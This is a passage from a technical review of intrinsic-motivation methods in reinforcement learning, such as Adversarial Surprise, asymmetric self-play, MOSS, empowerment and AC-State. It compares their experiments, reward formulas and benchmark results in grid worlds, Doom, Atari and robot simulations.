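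At first, the agent moves at random. After fairly little training, Control learns to find the door and enter the dark room during its first turn. According to the paper, SMiRL can learn this too.

Explore learns to take the agent back into the noisy room, to the point furthest from the door. Control then has only the unscored half of its second turn, about 16 steps, to get the agent out before the noise starts to lower Control's reward. If the agent starts far enough from the door, Control can't get it out in time.

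After another long period without visible change, Control learns to prevent this. During its first turn, it goes into the dark room and closes the door behind it, which makes it harder for Explore to learn to get the agent back to the noise.

This is the best evidence that the game teaches something that avoiding surprise alone does not. An agent with no opponent gains little from closing the door once it is in the dark room, but Control benefits because Explore is about to take over. That benefit comes a whole turn later, so Control has learned to use part of the environment for its delayed effect, even though the door is in a different place each time.

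Another possible explanation is that the flashing lights are visible through the open door, so closing it also reduces surprise immediately. In that case, SMiRL might learn to close it too. Running SMiRL in this grid would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report whether SMiRL closes the door.

The final behaviour also fits poorly with the theory behind the method. Explore is meant to stop Control from staying in a dark room, yet here Control learns to shut the agent in one. Explore acts through the same body and may be able to open the door again, but this takes extra steps and Explore must first learn how. Until it does, the agent sees less of its environment than before. More control therefore doesn't always lead to more exploration, although it does in the house, where Control's success with the switch makes Explore try other rooms.

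### Scores in Doom and Atari

Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on Doom and four Atari games without giving them the game's reward, then measured how much of it the agents collected. They gave two reasons to expect high scores: many games reward progress, which usually means reaching new places, and death sends the player back to the start, a sudden change that Control should learn to avoid. They acknowledged that the method might not match every game's objective.

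Adversarial Surprise did best in TakeCover, one of the two Doom scenarios in which SMiRL had earlier learned to dodge fireballs. Its agents learned to keep moving while avoiding the fireballs. SMiRL did poorly this time, perhaps because the training conditions differed. In the earlier experiments, Berseth and colleagues had made their agents invulnerable during training.

Adversarial Surprise also scored highest in three of the four Atari games: Assault, Berzerk and Space Invaders. SMiRL won in Freeway, where the player must cross a busy road. According to the paper, keeping surprise low in Freeway is close to staying alive and not being hit by cars, while in the other games SMiRL hides from enemies. RND did well in some games, but its scores often fell later in training as its novelty reward ran out.

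A high score in these games doesn't show that an agent has learned to control what surprises it. Burda and colleagues found that Atari scores often rose even when agents learned only from prediction error, which doesn't reward control. Some games also let players get high scores in unintended ways. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) calls these "score exploits" and lists games in which an agent can find one just by sometimes acting at random. It classes Berzerk as easy to explore, so a good score there is also weak evidence of good exploration.

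Later experiments make the connection between score and control look even weaker. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simplified versions of five Atari games. In Space Invaders, agents that learned from the game's score ended up with about as much entropy in their observations as agents acting at random. An agent can therefore become good at this version of the game without reducing the entropy of what it observes. If the full game is similar, a high score there isn't much evidence that Control has reduced that entropy.

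They also got the opposite result for Freeway in the original Atari version, where their surprise-minimising agent scored an average of zero over five runs. This may be because it used a different learning algorithm from the 2021 experiments. Either way, minimising surprise evidently doesn't always teach an agent to cross the road in Freeway.

The Atari set-up may also have given agents a hint about the task. Fickinger and colleagues emptied the density model's record whenever the agent lost a life. The next observations would look unfamiliar, which presumably lowers Control's reward and gives it an incentive to avoid losing lives. Burda and colleagues had removed this sort of hint from their study.

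### Reliability and later tests

The original experiments were small, and their reporting makes it hard to tell how reliable the method is. For every method, Fickinger and colleagues report the best three of six runs, which they describe as a measure of best-case performance. If results are roughly normally distributed across runs, the best three of six will average about 0.7 standard deviations above the true mean, so methods with more variable results gain more from the selection. The error bars cover only the selected runs, so they leave out much of the variation.

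This would matter most if Adversarial Surprise were unstable in training, as two later papers suggest. Hugessen and colleagues, who include one of the method's original designers, write that it is susceptible to unstable training dynamics. Zhao and colleagues say that adversarial games are known to be hard to train. The concern is reasonable, since each policy's best behaviour changes whenever the other learns something. But neither group presents a test of it for Adversarial Surprise, and the work that Zhao and colleagues cite concerns networks that generate images. Publishing all six runs would have helped to show whether the method's training is unstable.

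Fickinger and colleagues presented the method at a workshop of the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning and released a longer account as a preprint. Workshop papers are usually reviewed less strictly than main conference papers, so independent tests of the method are especially valuable.

Zhao and colleagues ran one such test for a paper in the main track of a leading machine-learning conference. They used a benchmark of simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. Agents first trained on intrinsic reward alone, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks with a task reward. Each method had 12 random seeds. The researchers tested the two policies from Adversarial Surprise separately and labelled them Alice and Bob. The table averages the reported scores over the four tasks for each robot:

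| Method | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Surprise (Bob) | 579 | 420 | 141 |
| Adversarial Surprise (Alice) | 556 | 410 | 130 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 499 | 311 | 97 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 398 | 488 | 119 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own method | 791 | 676 | 150 |

Adversarial Surprise ranked around the middle of the methods tested. It did better than the three curiosity methods with the arm and slightly better than RND with the walker, but much worse than RND with the four-legged robot. Bob had the highest score of any method on one of the arm's tasks, 166 compared with 150 for the next best, but the standard errors were 12 and about 6, so the difference could easily be chance.

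Before training with a task reward, both policies scored much lower than RND. Their average score on the walker's tasks was about 55, compared with 228 for RND. On the four-legged robot's tasks, they averaged 153 and 179, compared with 457 for RND. What the policies had learned from the game was of little direct use for these tasks.

These results are independent evidence about how well the method prepares an agent for later tasks, but they don't test its main claims. The robots observe their state directly, their movements have no random element, and nothing outside disturbs them. Control can therefore keep surprise low by making the robot stay still, and Explore has no noise to expose it to. Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments in Doom, where enemies appear at random, but didn't test Adversarial Surprise there. The evidence that the method leads agents to visit more rooms, press switches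 and close the door still appears to come only from the original experiments.

The robot tests also show a practical drawback of using two separate policies. The policies share neither parameters nor data, so Zhao and colleagues had to give Adversarial Surprise 4 million steps of initial training, 2 million for each policy. Each of the other methods got 2 million in total. Their own method trains a single network both to seek surprise and to avoid it.

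## Other ways to combine seeking and avoiding surprise

Researchers had set two learners against each other over surprise long before Adversarial Surprise. Schmidhuber dates his own version to 1997–2002. Two modules, which he calls the left brain and the right brain, start from random instructions and together build a program that serves as an experiment. They then bet on its result. If their predictions differ, the system rewards the module that was right and penalises the other. Either module can refuse an experiment if it expects to lose the bet.

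Each module wins what the other loses. Neither can predict the next picture on a random screen better than chance, so neither gains by betting on it for long. If both can already predict a result, they have nothing to bet on. A module can keep gaining only while it can predict something that the other can't, and the loser can learn from each lost bet. The effect is similar to rewarding learning progress. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, similarly argues that data interest an observer only while the observer is learning to predict or compress them better. As with learning progress, a lamp on a timer can yield as much reward as one that the agent operates.

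### One policy sets tasks for another

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to restore the state in which she began. If the agent sees only part of its environment, Bob only has to reproduce what was visible.

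The rewards depend on how many steps each policy takes:

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B is all the time that was left in the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 25, Alice earns 15γ and Bob loses 25γ. If Bob fails at the same task, t_B is set to the remaining 70 steps and Alice earns 60γ. If Alice takes 30 steps to set a task and Bob fails, Alice earns only 20γ. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the quickest task that Bob can't yet complete, so the tasks become harder as Bob improves.

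Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a finite, deterministic environment, this game ends with Bob able to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. They assume that episodes can start in any state and that Bob can always repeat or reverse Alice's task as quickly as Alice set it. If Alice were earning a reward on some task, Bob could do better by learning a faster route, so the two policies can't both be optimal until Alice earns nothing. If Bob were slow at a task that Alice never set, Alice could earn a reward by setting it.

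Their experiments include direct evidence that the policies learn to use objects. One grid world was divided by a wall with a door, and had a light switch and a second switch that opened the door. Early in training, Alice used none of these objects before handing over to Bob, but later used one, then two, then all three. A random policy in Alice's place never used more than one. Bob then learned to turn on the light, open the door and reach a flag on the other side in far fewer attempts than an agent trained on that task alone. The comparison counts only attempts at the flag task, not the self-play.

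### Why Alice wins in a random environment

The argument about Bob's skill fails if the environment is random. If Alice stops after one step in front of the screen in the four-room house, while it shows picture 41, Bob has to make the agent see picture 41 again, but he can only wait for it. Each new picture has a 1 in 97 chance of being picture 41. With 79 steps left, Bob fails about 44% of the time, and Alice earns an average of about 53γ.

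After learning to stand at the screen and wait, Bob can't get any better at the task. Alice's reward doesn't fall, so Alice has no reason to set a different task. Any other task becomes less rewarding for Alice as Bob gets better at it.

The game even gives Bob a reason not to use the switch, because picture 41 can't appear while the screen is off. This may be why agents trained with asymmetric self-play never learned to press the switch in the experiments by Fickinger and colleagues.

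An experimenter can avoid the problem by leaving the pictures out of Bob's task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did something like this in the strategy game StarCraft. Matching the exact state of the game is almost impossible, so Bob only needed at least as many units and minerals as Alice. In a task with a simulated swimming worm, only the worm's final location counted. The policies learned to control these features, but the experimenters had chosen in advance which features counted.

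Even without noise, Alice may set too narrow a range of tasks, because Alice earns the most reward by repeatedly setting whatever Bob finds hardest. With the worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

### An adversary that predicts actions

Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*, reward surprising actions instead of surprising observations. An actor-critic agent normally has two networks: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. They add an adversary that learns to predict the actor's choices. The actor's bonus for taking action a in state s is

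c [log π(a|s) − log π_adv(a|s)]

where π is the actor's probability of taking the action, π_adv is the probability the adversary assigned to it, and c is a weight that shrinks during training. The actor also receives the task reward.

Suppose the actor presses a switch half the time, but the adversary expects a press only 10% of the time. Without c, the bonus is ln 5, or 1.61, for pressing and −0.59 for not pressing. The average is 0.51, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The adversary trains to reduce this divergence, but it learns more slowly than the actor. Its predictions therefore reflect how the actor used to behave, and the actor earns the bonus by behaving differently.

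Random pictures don't produce this bonus by themselves, because the adversary doesn't have to predict them. But the bonus doesn't depend on what an action does, so changing from one useless button to another can earn as much as starting to use a switch that works.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the method on the nine-room Doom map that Pathak and colleagues had used for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. With the task reward included, their agent had an average score of 0.96 after 4 million steps. The curiosity module scored zero at that point but reached 0.95 by 6 million steps, and Random Network Distillation (RND) scored zero throughout the 10 million steps.

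They also removed the task reward in a grid world with ten rooms, where the agent had to open doors and reach the last room within 200 steps. It succeeded in about 15% of episodes, while random agents never did. The result shows that varied behaviour can lead an agent to use doors. However, in all their tests except Doom, the method also used counts of how often the agent had visited each state during the episode, so the success may not be due to the adversary alone.

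### Two sets of skills in one network

Mixture of Surprises (MOSS), a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses no opponent. Its network takes the state and a list of 64 numbers, called a skill vector, and different vectors can produce different behaviour. The method draws each number at random, between 0 and 1 for surprise-seeking skills and between −1 and 0 for surprise-avoiding skills. The agent uses seeking skills for the first half of each episode and avoiding skills for the second half, with a new vector every 50 steps.

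The method estimates surprise by comparing each transition, meaning a state and the one after it, with others from the agent's experience. The reward is

r = ± log(1 + d)

where d is the average distance to the most similar transitions, measured in learned features. The sign is positive for seeking skills and negative for avoiding ones. With d = 3, a seeking skill earns 1.39 and an avoiding skill loses 1.39.

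Unlike Explore in Adversarial Surprise, a seeking skill in MOSS earns a reward for its own observations, so in the four-room house it can collect reward by watching the screen. The avoiding skills then take over in front of the screen and can press the switch or leave the room.

Zhao and colleagues built MOSS on Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), which uses only the surprise-seeking reward. On the unsupervised reinforcement-learning benchmark of simulated robots, MOSS had the best overall result of the methods they tested, with an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) 6% higher than CIC's. Nearly all the improvement came from the four-legged robot, where MOSS scored about 150 points above CIC's average of 524. MOSS led by only 8 points with the walker and 5 with the arm.

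Most of the directly useful behaviour seems to come from seeking surprise. Before any training with a task reward, MOSS's surprise-seeking skills for the four-legged robot scored 370 at running, 767 at standing and 306 at walking, while its surprise-avoiding skills scored 45, 110 and 43. Practising both may still have helped, since CIC, which only sought surprise in training, scored 248, 493 and 250 on the same tasks. On the walker, however, CIC scored higher than MOSS on all four tasks before task training.

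The balance between the two rewards also matters. When Zhao and colleagues increased the share of surprise-seeking from 50% to 60% for the walker, its final running score rose from 531 to 599. When they used the same range of skill vectors for both rewards, so that the network's input did not indicate which reward applied, performance was poor.

The robots in this benchmark normally face no random disturbances, but in a separate test the researchers added noise to about 30% of the walker's actions. CIC's performance fell, while MOSS's barely changed. This shows that MOSS can tolerate noise, but not whether it would learn to turn noise off, because the agent had no way to do so.

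The Doom tests are more relevant because enemies throw fireballs at the agent. After training with a task reward, MOSS scored 510 in DefendTheLine and 63,497 in TakeCover, while a version that only avoided surprise scored 462 and 51,793. These results suggest that adding surprise-seeking helps even in an environment that is already full of surprises. But the results table leaves out CIC, so it doesn't show whether avoiding surprise helps there. The set-up also divided each episode into five parts instead of two.

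A fixed schedule can make the agent avoid surprise in a quiet room and seek it in a noisy one. Zhao and colleagues tried switching between the two based on how much the network's estimates of future reward varied between skills. For the four-legged robot, this raised the walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered the standing score from 911 to 869. The rule needed tuning and extra computation, so they kept the fixed schedule.

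### Choosing the sign by the change in entropy

Before each episode, the surprise-adaptive agent of Hugessen and colleagues uses a multi-armed bandit to choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. The reward for avoiding surprise is the same kind as SMiRL's, and the reward for seeking it has the opposite sign. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks from a few options, tracks how well each has done, and sometimes tries the less-used ones in case they have improved.

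The bandit can't simply compare the two rewards, because they have opposite signs and measure success differently. Instead, it scores each episode by

f = |H_agent − H_random| / |H_random|

where H_agent is the entropy of the states the agent visited in that episode, according to its density model. H_random is the average entropy for an agent acting at random, which the researchers measure before training.

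Suppose the random agent's entropy is 2.0 nats. If the surprise-avoiding reward leads to an entropy of 1.8, it scores 0.2/2.0 = 0.1. If the surprise-seeking reward leads to 3.0, it scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. The bandit therefore learns to select the surprise-seeking reward more often.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the agent in environments that favour different choices. In Maze, nothing moves except the agent, which can look for a goal. In Butterflies, it can catch butterflies that move about at random. Both have a small version of 10 by 10 cells and a large one of 32 by 32. The agents learned without a task reward, and the results come from five runs:

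| Environment | Reward with the larger effect on entropy | Adaptive agent's choice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, both sizes | Seeking | Seeking | Reaches the goal |
| Butterflies, small | About equal | Seeking | Avoids butterflies |
| Butterflies, large | Avoiding | Avoiding | Catches more than half |
| Tetris | Avoiding | Avoiding | Keeps the game going |

An agent that always avoided surprise stood still in Maze. One that always sought surprise left the butterflies flying because they make the scene more varied. The adaptive agent did well in both Maze and the large Butterflies map. In Maze, it found the goal more consistently than an agent trained on the task reward.

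In the small Butterflies map, even a random agent caught most of the butterflies. Catching the rest lowered entropy about as much as avoiding butterflies raised it, and the adaptive agent settled on avoiding them. The agent trained on the task reward caught most of the butterflies, so this map is an exception to the paper's claim that the adaptive agent did at least as well as that agent in all these environments.

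Results on simplified Atari games were mixed. The adaptive agent did about as well as one trained on the game's score in Freeway and Breakout, but entropy had little connection to score in Seaquest, Asterix and Space Invaders. On the original Freeway, the agent trained on the score did best, and the adaptive agent did slightly better than the one that always sought surprise.

### Is the change in entropy a fair measure of control?

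Hugessen and colleagues argue that a random agent can't respond to what happens around it, so an agent that produces a very different entropy from a random agent's must be exerting control. This is reasonable, but the agent may control only where it goes.

Suppose the screen in the four-room house stays on and a random agent spends equal time in each room. An agent that always seeks surprise can raise the entropy from the random agent's 2.53 nats to 4.61, for a score of 0.82. An agent that always avoids surprise can reduce the entropy to zero by staying in a quiet room, for a score of 1. The bandit therefore selects avoiding surprise, and the agent ends up in a dark room.

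Now suppose the screen has 1,000 pictures. The random agent's entropy is 3.11 nats, and seeking surprise can raise it to 6.91, which scores 1.22. Staying in a quiet room still scores 1, so the bandit now favors watching the screen. The agent's control over the house hasn't changed, and it doesn't need to use the switch in either case.

An experiment with different numbers of butterflies in the large map shows a similar problem. With very few butterflies, the adaptive agent learned to catch nearly all of them. With many, it learned to avoid them, because the random agent was already catching a large number by accident. At intermediate densities, it kept switching between the two rewards. The agent could catch butterflies at every density, but which reward it chose depended on how well the random agent did.

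The score can also be zero when an agent has full control. Suppose that random button presses keep a lamp on half the time. An agent that can turn the lamp on and off at will, and also keeps it on half the time, produces the same entropy of ln 2, so its score is zero.

For choosing a reward, the score only has to rank the better option higher, and it did so in Maze, Tetris and the large Butterflies map. But the bandit keeps the same reward for a whole episode, so neither choice suits a building with a quiet wing to explore and a noisy wing to bring under control. One could measure what the switch does by starting the agent beside it with the screen on and comparing the next observation after different actions. That comparison doesn't depend on how a random agent behaves or on which room the agent prefers.

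## Rewarding control directly

Comparing what an agent observes after different actions can itself serve as a reward. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), empowerment was meant to unify drives as different as making money, leading a gang and keeping a healthy blood sugar level. All of these drives seem to leave an individual with more options.

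### Empowerment in the four-room house

The empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; O′ | s)

where A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, O′ is the observation that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. The mutual information I is a difference between two entropies:

I(A; O′) = H(O′) − H(O′ | A)

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term favours a wide range of outcomes, and the second subtracts the variety that remains once the action is known. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as the capacity of a communication channel from the agent's actions, through the environment, to its later observations. Empowerment is usually measured in bits, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats.

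When the agent is at the switch and the screen is on, the next observation always shows whether it pressed the switch. Empowerment is therefore one bit, the maximum entropy of a choice between two actions.

If a button that picks a random picture replaces the switch, and the screen also changes by itself at every step, each picture has a probability of 1/97 whether or not the agent presses the button. The observation carries no information about the action, so empowerment is zero.

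The table compares empowerment with surprise under a perfect forward model. Both are in bits, and the surprise values are for the agent's most surprising action.

| Device | Surprise | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Button that picks a random picture on a screen that changes anyway | 6.60 | 0 |
| Switch that turns the changing screen off | 6.60 | 1 |
| Button that replaces a still picture with a random one | 6.60 | 0.96 |
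| 97 buttons, each with its own fixed picture | 0 | 6.60 |

Inverse-dynamics features fail when a picture stays still until the agent changes it with a remote control. Empowerment rewards the agent for being able to choose whether the picture changes. This reward never exceeds one bit, while the surprise keeps growing with the number of possible pictures.

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) points out that the agent need not carry out any of the action sequences that count towards it. In the house, the agent can earn its one bit just by standing at the switch. If the switch can only turn the screen off, pressing it leaves the agent no further choice there, so the reward favours leaving the screen on. If the switch can also turn the screen back on, the agent has one bit whether the screen is on or off, and so has no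 reason to prefer it off.

Empowerment doesn't ensure exploration either. In a deterministic environment, it equals the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach in a given number of steps. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) notes that an agent maximising empowerment therefore heads for the state from which it can reach the most futures. In a maze with two rooms, this state is the doorway, and once there the agent may have no reason to enter either room.

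### Estimating empowerment from images

With four actions and ten steps, there are already more than a million action sequences, and the definition requires the best distribution over all of them. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the calculation "notoriously expensive". It is even harder with images, because the agent needs to know how likely each observation is after each sequence. It rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't estimate these probabilities by counting.

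*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) considers sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, without reacting to what happens along the way, and uses neural networks to approximate the result. One common approximation uses an inverse model:

I(A; O′) ≥ H(A) − L

where L is the model's average loss. The inequality holds because no model can guess the action better than the observations allow.

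For an agent that presses the switch half the time, the estimate is zero until the model learns to detect the blank screen, and one bit afterwards. The agent therefore gets no reward for control that its model can't yet detect. This may partly explain why rewarding estimated empowerment did not lead to control in the tests by Rhinehart and colleagues.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* considers a reward that avoids the maximisation by using the agent's own policy:

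r = log [p(o′ | s, a) / p(o′ | s)]

An agent that presses the switch half the time earns an average of one bit per step with the screen on, but one that presses it 90% of the time earns only 0.47 bits. The reward encourages the agent to vary its choices rather than to use the switch for some purpose.

### Novelty in what the agent controls

Another approach still rewards novelty, but only in controllable features. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find the part of an Atari screen that the player controls. "Contingency awareness" is a term from psychology for recognising which events depend on one's own actions.

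Their model divides the screen into a 9 by 9 grid. For each square, a network predicts the agent's last action from what is in the square and how it has changed. The model then combines these predictions using weights that add up to 1. Training the model to predict the action correctly moves the weight towards the squares that respond to the agent's actions, and the square with the most weight serves as an estimate of where the player's character is.

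The agent receives a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has been in the same situation. A situation is the character's estimated location, a label for the room, and the game score so far. The table shows scores on five of the eight games tested, averaged over three runs. One comparison method counts similar whole images, and another reads the character's true location from the game's memory.

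| Game | No bonus | Whole images | Learned location | True location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Freeway | 7.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 2,177 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Venture | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

The method scored 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge with a stronger learning algorithm and randomly repeated actions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this is similar to the performance of RND, which rewards novelty whether or not the agent caused it.

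They also measured how accurately the model had learned to locate the character. In four games, its estimate was typically off by one or two squares. The error rose when the agent entered an unfamiliar room, then quickly fell again. This is direct evidence about the learned representation, which most work on surprise rewards lacks, but two squares is a large error on a grid nine squares wide.

The agent's location leaves out most of what a player can change. Picking up a key affects the agent's situation only by raising the score, which comes from the task. The comparison with whole images also changes several things at once, so part of the improvement may come from the room labels or the score.

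*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, replaces the location with inverse-dynamics features, which it calls the "controllable state". The agent stores these features in a memory that starts empty in each episode, and its bonus is again roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar entries in the memory. An RND novelty score can multiply the bonus by up to 5 but can't reduce it, so the agent always has a reason to revisit familiar places in a new episode.

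One experiment tested how much the features matter, using a maze of 21 by 21 cells where every piece of wall took one of five random colours at each step. The agents received no task reward. With trained inverse-dynamics features, the agent followed each branch as far as it could, then turned back to find unexplored parts. With an untrained network's features, or with RND alone, agents learned to avoid the walls, since touching one ended the episode, but they did not search the maze branch by branch. Moving back and forth between two cells was enough to produce new colours.

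This result is much clearer than the one from the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, where inverse-dynamics features did little better than random features on Atari. This is probably because the maze is full of noise that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and inverse-dynamics features can leave out that kind of noise.

The full agent trains 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the intrinsic reward. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where earlier agents had not scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-designed features. It visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before getting any reward from the game. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 10,400, the same as its base algorithm combined with RND. Across all 57 Atari games, its median score was about 1,350% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the agent it builds on.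 These scores don't isolate the effect of the controllable features, because the method also adds the memory.

As Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge, their features share the weakness of other one-step inverse models and can miss delayed effects.

### Inverse models that span several steps

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* proposes a method called AC-State, which guesses an action from observations further apart. It assumes that the hidden state has two parts. One part, s, depends on the agent's actions, and the other, e, changes by itself:

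s′ = T(s, a), e′ ~ Tₑ(e)

The encoder f turns each observation x into one of a limited number of labels. A model then guesses the first action taken between two observations k steps apart, with the loss

−log p(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where k varies at random from 1 to a maximum of K. Of all the encoders that achieve the lowest possible loss, the method looks for the one with the fewest labels. This second requirement removes details such as the pictures on a screen that changes by itself, which the loss alone would allow the encoder to keep.

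The ring of six states, where a one-step inverse model can merge opposite states, shows why the extra steps help. Suppose the agent can also stay put. From state 2, it can reach state 4 in two steps only by moving forward first, and state 1 only by moving back or staying put first. An encoder that merges states 1 and 4 removes this information about the first action, so its loss is higher.

AC-State's designers prove that, with unlimited data, their method recovers s exactly. The proof makes several assumptions:

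- The controllable part has a finite number of states and changes deterministically, and the agent can get from any of them to any other within D steps.
- The uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part.
- Each observation is enough to identify the hidden state.
- The policy that gathers data ignores the uncontrollable part and keeps trying every action in every controllable state.
- K is at least D.

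The four-room house violates the third assumption, because an agent in a quiet room can't see whether the screen is on. The remote control violates the first, because pressing the button has a random effect. The assumption about the policy matters especially for surprise rewards. A policy that reacts to random pictures gathers data that the proof doesn't cover.

The researchers tested AC-State on a real robot arm with nine positions, in front of a television, flashing lights and moving toys. AC-State identified the arm's position perfectly. A one-step inverse model merged three positions (centre-left, centre and centre-right), as the theory predicted, and an autoencoder merged positions that looked similar.

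In another test, the agent saw nine mazes at once, each with a separately controlled character. An encoder trained on one character's actions learned that character's position and discarded the positions of the other eight. This test is close to the ideal one with two identical lamps, because the characters differ only in whose actions move them. The result is probably the best evidence that a method can learn to represent what an agent controls.

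AC-State did not need a surprise reward to learn these representations, but it did need varied data, which random actions don't always provide. When a third of the actions in the maze sent the agent back to the start, random behaviour failed to explore the maze, but a policy that planned routes to rarely visited controllable states reached every part of it. Seeking novelty can therefore help an agent find out what it controls, while the inverse model determines which features to keep.

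The original guarantee was too strong. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, show that the loss separates two states only if the agent can reach both from the same starting state in exactly the same number of steps. They give an example with four states where D is 3 but the smallest such number is 4, so AC-State with K = 3 merges two states that the agent can choose between. They prove that K = 2D² + D, or 210 steps when D = 10, is enough whenever such a number exists.

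Some states can't be told apart with any number of steps. If the agent in the ring has to move at every step, it alternates between odd and even states whatever it does. It can never reach opposite states from the same starting point in the same number of steps, so a multi-step model also merges them. Merging is harmless here because the agent can't affect the alternation. In other environments with regular cycles, merging loses information about something the agent can control. Levine and colleagues solve this by also training the encoder so that its current label and the action predict its next label, and prove that the combined method works for a large class of environments.

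Newer work has moved away from the conditions of these proofs. *Sensorimotor World Models*, published in June 2026, trains an encoder with a one-step inverse model in environments with continuous states and actions, and doesn't limit the number of labels. The paper notes that its setting falls outside AC-State's guarantee in each of these respects.

### Skills for things that are hard to control

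Skill discovery trains a policy to behave differently depending on a randomly chosen label, called a skill. An observer should be able to tell from the agent's states which skill it is using. The easiest way to achieve this is often trivial, such as moving a robot arm to different places without touching anything.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives agents more reward for changes that are hard to bring about. The method trains a model of how states usually change under the agent's current skills, and treats a change as large if the model gives it a low probability. Arm movements soon become likely under the model, so the agent can earn more reward by moving an object. In simulations, robot arms learned to move objects without any task reward.

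This method also uses surprise, since it rewards unlikely changes, but only when they go in the direction that the agent's skill specifies. A screen that shows random pictures produces unlikely changes at every step, but no skill can determine which picture comes next, so the agent should get no reward from the screen on average.

### A machine with a display and an alarm

Control over something doesn't always lead to knowledge. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026 preprint) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose permanently between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off for good. Playing keeps the display on but reveals nothing about the alarm. The agent can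 hear the alarm in either case.

The display shows a digit and a colour. The agent's button press determines the digit, and the colour is random, with two equally likely values. The agent already knows these rules, so it can't learn anything by watching the display.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record of one could stand in for the record of the other. An agent that inspected can simulate the display, since it knows the rules, and copy what it heard from the alarm. An agent that played can't recover the answer it skipped. However long the silence lasts, the alarm may still ring later, so in the worst case its answer is no better than a coin toss. Inspecting is therefore strictly better by this standard, but several common rewards favour playing:

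| Reward | Inspecting | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus over 10,000 steps | At most 202 | At least 278 |
| Surprise at each display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment at each display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gained at the start | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The count bonus is 1/√n the n-th time an observation appears. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but the same blank display, while playing gives it several different observations. Rewarding surprise favours playing because the random colour yields one bit of surprise each time, even for an agent with perfect forecasts. Every policy that maximises discounted surprise skips inspection, whatever the discount.

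Empowerment fails for a different reason. It rewards the agent for controlling the digit and gives no reward for the random colour, but choosing the digit teaches the agent nothing about the alarm. A reward for control can therefore avoid the noisy-TV problem and still lead the agent to give up useful knowledge.

The practical loss in this example is smaller than the worst case suggests. Viteri and colleagues set the probability that the alarm never rings at 1/2, and make each successive delay half as likely as the one before. After ten alarm steps without a ring, an agent that skipped inspection assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to a later ring. Skipping inspection means the agent doesn't get an early answer, but on average it soon becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring.

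### When rewarding changes in belief works

Rewards based on the agent's beliefs can avoid this mistake. The agent assigns a probability to each possible version of the environment, updates these probabilities after each observation, and earns a reward for the change. Viteri and colleagues examine four measures of change: information gain, the sum of squared changes, the Hellinger measure (squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities), and the sum of absolute changes. With any discount on later rewards, all four favour inspecting the alarm.

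A second example separates them. Sixteen equally likely environments correspond to the possible values of four hidden bits. One initial action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The total rewards without a discount are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
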